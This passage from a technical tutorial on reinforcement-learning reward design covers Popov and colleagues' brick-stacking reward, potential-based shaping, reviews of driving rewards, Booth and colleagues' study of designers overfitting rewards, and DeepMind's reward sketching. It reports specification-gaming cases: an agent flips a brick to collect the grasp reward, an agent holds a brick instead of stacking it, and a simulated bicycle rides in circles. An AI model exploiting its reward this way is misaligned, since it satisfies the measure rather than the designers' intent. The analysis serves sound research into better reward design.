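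## Writing a dense reward by hand for a robot that stacks bricks

Researchers who train robots in simulation can watch every attempt, whereas the designers of the sepsis rewards could not watch their policies treat patients. Sometimes these researchers write down how a reward went wrong. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind taught a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, and described their reward piece by piece. Their agent learned online, by practising in the simulator, but anyone who wanted to learn the task offline with a dense reward would have to use a formula like theirs to compute rewards for the recorded attempts.

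The arm has six joints and three fingers, and each action sets the speeds of all nine. An attempt lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

### The pieces of the reward

The simplest reward for this task is 1 when the first brick sits on the second, and 0 otherwise. Sparse rewards of this kind were enough to teach the agent to lift a brick, or to stack one already in its gripper, but not to do the full task, because an arm that moves at random almost never picks up a brick and then stacks it. Popov and colleagues therefore wrote a "composite" reward that rises as the agent gets through the stages of the task.

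| Stage | What the formula checks | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the first brick | Distance from the fingertips' meeting point to the brick | 0, rising to 0.125 |
| At the brick | Whether that meeting point is inside a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasped | Whether the brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying | Distance from the held brick to its place on the second brick | 0.25, rising to 0.5 |
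| Stacked | Whether the first brick sits on the second | 1.0 |

The agent collects these amounts at every step, so a stack finished early in the attempt goes on paying 1.0 until time runs out.

Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward, with ten agents for each. They also tried starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper.

| Version | Both bricks on the table at the start | Some attempts start with the brick in the gripper |
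|---|---|---|
| Stack only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp and stack | Learns to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learn the full task |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Grasps much sooner, then gets no further | Better than from the table alone |
| All of these plus the distance terms | Learns the full task | Learns it faster and more reliably |

Only the most elaborate version of the reward worked from the normal starting position. In a final test of 1,000 random starts, the trained policy stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that training needed fewer than 10 million transitions, which 16 real robots could collect in less than 10 hours.

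The sparse reward succeeded in one set-up, where attempts began at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Every agent then learned to stack within a million transitions, without shaping. This requires a demonstrator or a trained controller, so somebody still has to supply knowledge of the task in another form. A dataset that includes successful stacks helps an offline learner in a similar way, because it already contains the states close to the goal.

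### What the designers had to know

To write the table of rewards, Popov and colleagues had to divide the task into stages and put them in an order that leads to a stack. They also had to choose which points on the hand and the bricks to measure: the place where the fingertips would meet, a box around the first brick, and a target position on top of the second. Finally, they had to set the reward amounts, which the task itself does not determine. They made grasping worth a quarter as much as stacking, and holding a brick just above its target worth half as much.

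The formula also depends on exact brick positions. The simulator provides these for nothing, but a real robot would need extra instruments to measure them. Popov and colleagues were already trying to learn from camera images instead, and had reached about 80% success on grasping alone. (Position data mattered to the policy as well as to the reward. When they left out the distances between hand and bricks and gave the agent only the raw positions, it needed two to three times as much practice.)

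They warn that a suitable reward for a task with several stages is often far from obvious and may take a lot of experimentation to find, and that a small mistake can make learning fail completely. They ran into three such failures.

In one case, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Both rewards worked as written, but neither depended on whether the grip allowed stacking.

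In one case, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the designers had measured the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the agent could raise by turning the brick upside down without picking it up. They suggest that a better description of a finished stack would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily leave out one of these conditions, because a person asked to stack bricks wouldn't need to be told them. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues add that a weaker learning algorithm might never have found the trick, so mistakes of this kind matter more as algorithms improve.

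In the remaining failure, the agent picked up the brick but did not stack it. Stacking required letting go of the brick, which ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

### When holding pays better than stacking

The published reward values show how this can happen. An agent that holds the brick right at its target earns about 0.5 per step. Suppose that n steps remain, and that releasing the brick and settling it takes k steps that earn nothing. Ignoring discounting:

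holding to the end = 0.5 × n

stacking = 1.0 × (n − k)

With n steps left and a release that takes k steps, stacking earns a total reward of n − k and holding the brick earns 0.5n, so stacking is better only if n is greater than 2k. If the release takes 10 steps, then with 100 steps left stacking earns 90 and holding earns 50. With 20 steps left both earn 10, and with fewer than 20 the agent does better to hold on.

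This assumes that the attempt always works. If it succeeds with probability p, and a dropped brick earns nothing for the rest of the episode, an attempt is worthwhile only if

p × (n − k) > 0.5 × n

The right-hand side is half of n, and n − k is smaller than n, so p must be above one half however much time is left. With 100 steps left and a 10-step release, p must be above 56%. An agent that succeeds less than half the time should therefore never try, and all agents start out below that rate.

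The agent might recover from a failure. If it can pick up the dropped brick and return to its target in another 20 steps, a failed attempt with 100 steps left earns 35. The required success rate then falls to about 27%, which is still high for an agent that has just started learning.

If the holding reward is too high, the agent has no reason to let go of the brick. Lowering it to 0.25 per step reduces the required success rate, with no recovery, from 56% to 28%. But giving 0.25 for a held brick wherever it is amounts to removing the distance term for carrying, so the agent gets no guidance towards the second brick. The version with rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking also lacked that term, and from the normal start it never got past grasping.

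Popov and colleagues could spot the problem by watching the agent. In offline training, nobody sees the policy act until training is finished. If the recordings came from a clumsy operator who often dropped the brick but also held it still for long stretches, holding would get the higher Q-value under the same reward labels, and the mistake would be discovered only when the policy ran on the robot.

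### Shaping that cancels out

A shaping reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the score Φ is called the potential, avoids this problem. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any Φ. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, adding any other kind of reward may change the best policy.

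A bicycle simulation from 1998 shows what can happen without the second term. It rewarded the rider for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and the rider learned to ride in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives a version with numbers. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and with no discounting the rider can repeat this until it has earned more than the goal is worth. If the bonus is instead a difference of potentials, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, so the round trip earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

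The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Over three steps, the discounted shaping terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a trajectory of N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) depends only on where the trajectory began, so no action can affect it. The Q-values show the same thing state by state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Q-value recursion gives

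Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ · max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))

This is the ordinary recursion for the shaped reward, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action is unchanged.

That leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the last state, which does depend on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 100 + 9 = 109 for entering the good state and 900 for entering the worthless one. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it.

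For the bricks, the sparse reward is 1 per step for a finished stack, and the amounts for reaching, grasping and carrying become potentials. Holding the brick at its target has a potential of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, each further step of holding earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005. Without discounting, holding to the end earns −0.5 in total, because the potential drops to zero at the last step, while a successful stack earns (n − k) − 0.5. Stacking now earns more than holding whenever there is time to finish, and an attempt is worthwhile if it has any chance of success.

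*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but learning was much less sensitive to their scale.

### What the guarantee gives up

A reward that can't change the best policy also can't improve on the original reward. In the example with states S, T and B, an ordinary reward for getting closer could rank the recording that broke off at C above the one that ended in the dead end, but a potential-based reward can't. The recordings stop at C and the dead end, so both states need a potential of zero, and the final step from B earns −Φ(B) in either case. If every recording fails, potential-based shaping gives each one the same return as the sparse reward, apart from a constant for the starting state.

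In IQL, shaping lowers Q(s, a) and V(s) by the same Φ(s). The advantage Q − V doesn't change, so neither do the weights on the recorded actions, and a perfectly trained IQL ends up with the same policy. Shaping can therefore help only by making learning easier for an imperfect neural network, for instance by making value differences visible nearer to where they arise. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, shows that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards, so the potential works as a first guess at the values. A good first guess saves an online agent a lot of exploration, but it matters less to an offline learner, which can go over the same data until its values settle.

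Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, call the loss of information about failures "potential collapse". A robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never touched it. They add a second potential that counts the milestones the robot has reached and never goes down during an attempt, and they prove that the best policy stays the same. By Grześ's sum, though, that guarantee holds only if this potential also returns to zero when an attempt ends, which removes all the credit at the last step. The milestones may still speed up learning, because the credit arrives early, but they can't both preserve the best policy and permanently rank one failure above another.

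### Potentials without a designer

Recorded data can be used to estimate the ideal potential, which is the true value of each state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that this estimate can be badly wrong when the demonstrator saw something that the records leave out, a problem that also affects sepsis data. In the paper's example, a walking robot is either stable or unstable, and the right size for its next step can depend on a factor that only the demonstrator observes. For a robot that can't observe this factor, an unstable position is worth 5.0 and a stable one 5.5. Ordinary value estimates from a skilled demonstrator's recordings are 10 for both positions. Estimates from a poor demonstrator's recordings are −23 for unstable and −42 for stable, so a potential built from them would penalise the robot for regaining its balance.

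Their method computes an upper limit on the value instead. If the demonstrator took action a in a fraction p of the recorded visits to a state, the method believes the recorded results of a with weight p. For the rest, it assumes the highest possible reward b and the best possible next state:

upper limit V̄(s) = max over a of [ p · (average recorded r + V̄(s′)) + (1 − p) · (b + highest V̄) ]

With several datasets, it takes the lowest limit for each state. The walking robot's potentials are 9.0 for unstable and 9.5 for stable. Both are far too high, but their difference of 0.5 is exactly right.

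Li and colleagues then gave such potentials to an online learner in small grid worlds with a hidden wind. On three maps, the wind could blow the agent into lava. There, the agent found the best route efficiently only with their potentials, and potentials from ordinary value estimates slowed it down. On an empty map, all the potentials worked about equally well. Li and colleagues' potentials are optimistic. This suits an online agent, which can visit an overrated state and correct its mistake, but not an offline one.

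FLORA, a system built by Xu and colleagues, automates most of the work that Popov and colleagues did by hand, and does so offline. A language model uses five camera recordings of successful attempts to divide the task into stages and write a short program for the potential. An optimiser then sets the program's thresholds and weights. The program uses points on the gripper and the objects, tracked through the video, instead of exact object positions. A person or an object detector must first mark the relevant regions once per type of task. FLORA keeps the programs whose potential agrees with the stage labels and rises steadily over the five recordings.

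The robot then practises with the finished reward. After 20 minutes, a real arm could open a box and insert a peg in 20 out of 20 tests each. With a sparse reward, it had no successes at either task after 40 minutes, and after an hour it inserted the peg in 8 out of 20 tests. Unscrewing a light bulb and putting it on the table was harder. After an hour, the arm succeeded in 9 out of 20 tests with FLORA's reward and in none with the sparse reward. In each case, the arm's training also included demonstrations, 20 of them for the bulb.

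When a neural network replaced the program, it tracked progress through successful attempts almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 against time. But it was worse than the program at ranking good, partly successful and random attempts, and the correlation with the simulator's ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Five successes contain little information about what failure looks like, and the program's structure seems to supply some of that information.

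*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, instead of demonstrations. During training, the VLM compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to a goal described in about a sentence. A second network turns these preferences into a score between 0 and 0.9, which becomes the potential. The maximum stays below the goal reward of 1 so that the robot always gains by reaching the goal.

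The VLMs were small and often chose the wrong image. On a task where a simulated arm presses a button, the VLM chose correctly 59.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. Even so, the agent learned faster than with the hand-written dense reward that came with the simulator. On three tasks in a simulated kitchen, accuracy was between 60% and 75%, and the potentials improved on the sparse reward, though learning was slower and less reliable. On two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, accuracy was no better than chance and the gain was slight. Using the learned score directly as a reward, as an earlier method does, made it harder to learn good policies on three of the five tasks where Müller and Kudenko compared learning speed.

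In another test, they replaced the VLM with a program they could set to give wrong answers. Even when every answer was wrong, the agent eventually did better than with the sparse reward alone. They suggest that the shaping makes the agent explore more, whether or not it points towards the goal. An offline learner wouldn't get that part of the benefit.

In *World Potential Model* (2026), Zhao, Tang and colleagues give up the guarantee on purpose. They train language models to carry out long tasks in simulated environments. A second, frozen model judges which milestone the agent has reached, on a list made from the task description and one successful expert attempt. The added reward is a difference of potentials, but they discount later rewards more steeply than the formula requires, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel and two failed attempts can get different scores. Success rates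 were higher than with outcome-only training in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 percentage points. Their method also scores each step separately, while the outcome-only method gives every step of an attempt the same score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the guarantee.

*medR* (2026), which applies offline learning to hospital records, raises a more basic objection. Leaving the best policy unchanged is useful only if the original reward already describes ideal behaviour, and here that reward is based on mortality alone. *medR* still uses potentials to measure a patient's health, but treats choosing them as part of designing the reward itself.

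## How experts design rewards: a review of driving research and a controlled study

Popov and colleagues described the rewards that failed as well as the one that worked. Most papers print only the final formula, so readers can't tell how the designers arrived at it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so the researchers relied mostly on writing to the authors.

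### What a driving reward has to measure

A good drive gets the passengers to their destination quickly, without hitting anything, breaking the law, wasting fuel, wearing out the car or frightening anyone on board. It also affects pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and people who live along the road. Manufacturers, taxi firms and regulators have interests too, and the right balance between these groups varies from place to place. A reward designer has to turn each of these concerns into a number and combine the numbers, even though they have different units.

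Even progress towards the destination is hard to define. If it is measured as the fraction of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather ride in the second car. Obeying the law is even harder to measure, because the penalties include fines, lost hours and prison time. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which puts a price on small changes in the risk of death. They knew of no driving reward built this way.

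Much of a trip's value comes when the car arrives, which tempts designers to add rewards for whatever good drivers usually do along the way.

### Eight checks

The review proposes eight "sanity checks" that a designer can apply to a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table is flawed, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Problem | What to look for | Example from driving |
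|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | A penalty for changing lanes |
| Mismatched preferences | A trajectory that people agree is worse gets a higher return | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The reward accepts a higher chance of disaster than people would | One crash in six crossings |
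| Learnable loophole | Learned policies misbehave in a way that the reward encourages | A racing car that stays in the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No term for passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms count the same outcome | Penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers tune the reward until their algorithm performs well | All eight teams that described their process |
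| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | Nine of the ten papers studied in detail |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications shaped behaviour through the reward. Some designers rewarded the car for overtaking, and others penalised it for steering away from straight ahead or leaving the centre of the lane. Each of these terms encourages a reasonable habit that is wrong in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true objective or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

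### When crashing pays better than parking

To check preference ordering, a designer picks two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way and computes the return of each. The review compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which is plainly better. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

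One of the seven reward functions comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point for every metre of progress, with small terms for speed, damage and leaving the lane. On a 1-kilometre route, a full trip scores 1,003, a crash halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. A car that crashes loses future reward but keeps the reward it has already collected.

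All seven failing reward functions add reward for speed or distance as the car drives, and they come from papers that the review classes as using shaping. The other two, which rank parking above crashing, come from papers that it classes as free of shaping. Nine reward functions are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because the more reward a car receives while driving, the larger the crash penalty has to be to outweigh it.

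The returns are estimates. When a paper did not give the length of its route, Knox and colleagues usually assumed 1 kilometre. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes do not injure anyone.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

The two rewards that passed still had to face the check on indifference points. It asks how likely a trip must be to succeed before the reward makes setting off as good as staying parked. If p is that probability, then

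return for parking = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a car that never moves runs into the time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps:

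success = 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

crash halfway = −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

staying parked = −100 × 0.01 = −1

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Under this reward, a car that crashes on one in six crossings scores about the same as one that stays put, and any safer car is worth deploying. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this works out to one collision every 110 metres.

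The risk the designers accepted also depends on the time limit, so a reader can't work it out from the reward formula alone. The same paper allowed 60 seconds for intersections with a blocked view. If nothing else changes, the penalty for parking rises from 1 to 3, p falls to 0.65, and crossing scores as well as parking even if about one crossing in three ends in a crash.

The other reward that passed, for driving through crowds, was the strictest of the nine, and it allowed a collision about every kilometre. The review estimates that this is 2,000 times the rate at which drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash. They would therefore drive very roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, the equivalent of 100,000 crossings of the intersection. Since each successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than parking, the penalty for a collision there would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to set the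 limit at the drunk teenagers' crash rate.

Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, because an untrained agent crashes often and may learn never to move if crashes are penalized heavily. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a competent policy, or that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the driving improves. The problem is smaller offline because the agent learns from driving that has already been recorded, although a huge penalty could still make the value estimates unstable.

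Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found many of the same weaknesses in a later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They list a dozen publications that use a fixed collision penalty, which penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine leave out comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues call for a framework for validating driving rewards.

### A small world with food and water

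Knox and colleagues showed that published rewards were flawed, but not how their designers had gone wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues then studied designers directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They first surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

The experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move, eat or drink. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

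A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true objective is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. A designer might also reward the agent for not being thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues tested whether designers can overfit a reward. By their definition, a reward is overfitted if it outperforms some alternative under the algorithm and settings used to test it, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of both. They took 5,196 combinations of the four numbers, leaving out some that obviously encourage the agent to stay at the water. They trained Q-learning agents on each combination and counted the steps without hunger over all of training. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each update moves the estimates) and ranked the rewards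 again.

The rankings were almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, and none of the four correlations exceeded 0.12. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect in a smaller test with 107 rewards. With one reward, the agent spent about 232,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes under DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, but 107 steps under A2C, which adjusts the policy more directly.

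These totals include the early episodes, when the agent is still learning, so they reflect both learning speed and the quality of the final policy. Learning speed matters less offline, but offline results can also depend on the settings, as they did on the discount factor in the vasopressin study. A public dataset usually comes with one set of reward labels, which other teams use with algorithms the original designers never tried.

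### Thirty experts at work

In the main study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They could train agents and see the results, and they explained their thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers offered a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid.

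The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one participant used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone.

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues replaced each participant's algorithm with three standard ones and trained them on every reward the participant had tried. They counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier, rejected reward beat it by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, under at least one of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted. One participant had tried a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN, but submitted another that gave 1,031.

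The 22 included only participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. The 15 are half of the whole group. The test is also fairly easy to fail, because the threshold amounts to four extra steps per 200-step episode and losing under one of the three algorithms counts as failing.

The other main result does not depend on the learning algorithm. The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the true objective as the best policy for that objective. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have learned the wrong behaviour.

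### Good states and running totals

Booth and colleagues traced most of these errors to the habit of ranking the four situations from best to worst and giving each a matching score, which 83% of the participants did. A learning algorithm adds up the scores over the whole episode instead of treating them as a ranking, so a mediocre situation that lasts can be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this.

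One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The resulting scores were:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

As a ranking, this looks sensible. Now suppose that the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back. Roughly, it earns

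9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps. If it had stayed at the water, hungry but drinking, it could have earned 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The successful trip is also lucky, since thirst strikes on the way out about six times in ten. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. Popov and colleagues' robot held on to its brick for much the same reason.

Knowing about the trap wasn't always enough to avoid it. Another participant said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. But the reward function that participant submitted gave 0.5 for this situation, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

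A one-hour session on a single toy problem can't show how often professionals make such mistakes over months of work on a real robot. But real tasks are harder and usually have no exact objective to check a reward against. Designers' intuitions can also be useful. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) asked experts and non-experts to help agents learn faster, and found that reward shaping was effective and came naturally to them.

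### Trial and error without trials

In trial and error, the designer writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does, then revises the reward and repeats. With a fixed dataset, the designer can still do most of this. Trying a new reward may even be easy, since the designer only has to recompute the labels on the same recordings and train again. But watching the policy means running it, and a hospital can't test several sepsis policies on patients to find out which reward was a mistake.

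The driving review suggests that designers working offline lose a way to catch loopholes in their rewards. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers and thought that the designers had probably caught any through trial and error. Of their eight checks, only the one for loopholes requires watching a trained policy. A designer can do the others with the reward formula, some arithmetic and a record of how the reward was designed.

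Offline researchers often run their policies during development. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers report results after extensive tuning in the real environment (usually a simulator) without saying how many trials it took. They distinguish a strict version of the problem, with no trials before deployment, from one in which the researcher trains several policies and picks the best after a fixed number of test episodes. They focus on algorithm settings, but comparing candidate rewards would use the same limited test episodes, and four rewards with eight settings each would make 32 policies to compare.

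Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from recordings, is only a partial substitute. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that such methods generally need online data to tune their own settings. Their proposed method chooses an algorithm's settings from the recordings alone, but it relies on predicted returns, so it takes the reward as given. If the reward is wrong, even an accurate estimate of return doesn't show whether the policy does what the designer wants. To compare rewards, the designer needs a separate measure of success that the dataset also records, such as whether a patient survived.

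Automating reward design doesn't remove the need for trials either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes rewards and revises them after seeing the results. In one round on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them for a million steps each had success rates from 0% to 89%. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers who rated the videos judged the movement unnatural in all nine.

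A more promising offline option is to test the reward itself on existing recordings. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a score that compares a person's ranking of recorded trajectories with the ranking by return under the reward being tested. The score is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers repeatedly asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners chose correctly 65% of the time when they had only the formulas and the ranked recordings, and six of them did no better than chance. When they also had the score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. However, the "expert" ranking came from the true objective, so it was more reliable than a real person's would be.

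Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, working from pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. Six of them saw the agreement score and five didn't, and nobody could train a policy during the session. Policies trained afterwards on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six and 20% for the five. The groups are tiny, and the reported average and standard error for the five imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. Setting the weights was also laborious, with people in both groups making more than 40 adjustments each on average.

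Both studies used recordings of varied behaviour, which the researchers produced by training agents on different rewards. A dataset from one careful operator may contain no crashes or exploited loopholes, so a bad reward could rank everything in it as the expert would.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by inventing the trajectories. Language models first jointly select a few measurable quantities, such as the share of a population that is critically ill and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then generates pairs of imaginary outcomes, each described by totals for these quantities, collects judgements of which outcome in each pair is better, and fits the reward's weights to those judgements. On simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving, the resulting rewards matched the true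 reward's ranking of trajectories more closely than rewards written directly by a language model did. But the judgements came from the true reward or from a language model, so the experiments don't show whether people can judge imaginary outcomes consistently.

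## DeepMind's reward sketching: people label some episodes, a model labels the rest

People who would struggle to write a correct reward formula for stacking bricks can usually watch a video of a robot and tell whether it is getting closer to a stack. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind built a system that uses this ability. They described it in *A Framework for Data-Driven Robotics* (2019), which they revised as *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2020). Annotators draw reward curves for a small share of the recorded episodes. A neural network learns from these curves and labels the rest, and a policy then trains offline on the labeled episodes.

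The team used a real robot arm for three main tasks: lifting a green object, stacking a green object on a red one, and lifting a cloth. The arm works over a basket 35 centimetres square and receives ten commands a second. It has cameras around its cage and on its wrist, but the system doesn't measure where the objects are, so the team couldn't use a reward formula like the one Popov and colleagues wrote for their simulated bricks. A cloth has no fixed shape, so it would be hard even to decide which positions to measure.

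### From a demonstration to a policy

Training for a new task follows a loop:

1. An operator controls the robot remotely and demonstrates the task.
2. The demonstrations go into a store that holds everything the robot has done before.
3. Annotators draw reward curves for some of the stored episodes.
4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards from these drawings.
5. The reward model labels the whole store for the new task, and several policies train on it offline.
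6. The robot runs the most promising policies, and the recordings go into the store.
7. The team evaluates some policies more carefully, draws more curves where the reward model went wrong, and trains again.

The store, which Cabi and colleagues call NeverEnding Storage, keeps failures as well as successes. It also contains recordings of a script moving the gripper to random places and opening and closing it at random. The experiments used more than 400 hours of recordings, including 191 hours with cloth and other soft objects. Only about 600 episodes were full demonstrations of lifting or stacking. More often, an operator took over from a running policy partway through an attempt, which is a quick way to record how to handle an awkward situation.

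### Drawing a curve of progress

The team calls the drawing step reward sketching. The project's website, *data driven robotics*, has a working copy of the tool, which shows a video with an empty box below it. As the annotator moves the cursor along the box, the video jumps to the matching frame, and the height of the curve sets that frame's reward, from 0 to 1. A green band marks the values for frames in which the task is complete. For a stacking attempt, the curve might climb as the gripper closes on the green block, fall if the block slips, and reach the band once the block rests on the red one. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute.

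Annotators started with demonstrations, which show what success looks like. They also sketched episodes from other tasks, where the robot mostly fails at the new one, and in later rounds they concentrated on attempts by trained policies. In total, they sketched 894 episodes for lifting, 1,201 for stacking and 585 for the cloth. The cloth total is equal to about 1.6% of the number of episodes in the soft-object recordings, which is about 36,500.

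A sketch can be used to rank failed attempts, just as a hand-written dense reward can, because the curve for an attempt that lifts the block and then drops it rises higher than the curve for an attempt that never touches the block.

### Learning the order instead of the numbers

Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but they often used different scales. One person might give a firm grip 0.3 and another 0.5. A network trained to reproduce these values would learn a mixture of the annotators' scales, so Cabi and colleagues trained theirs to rank frames from worse to better.

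Take two frames from the same episode, x₁ and x₂. Let s be the sketched value of a frame and r the reward model's prediction. The ranking loss is

L_rank = max(0, r(x₁) − r(x₂) + 0.1) if s(x₂) − s(x₁) > 0.2, and 0 otherwise

If the annotator drew the reward for x₂ more than 0.2 higher than for x₁, the model should predict a reward for x₂ that is at least 0.1 higher, and the loss is the amount by which the prediction falls short.

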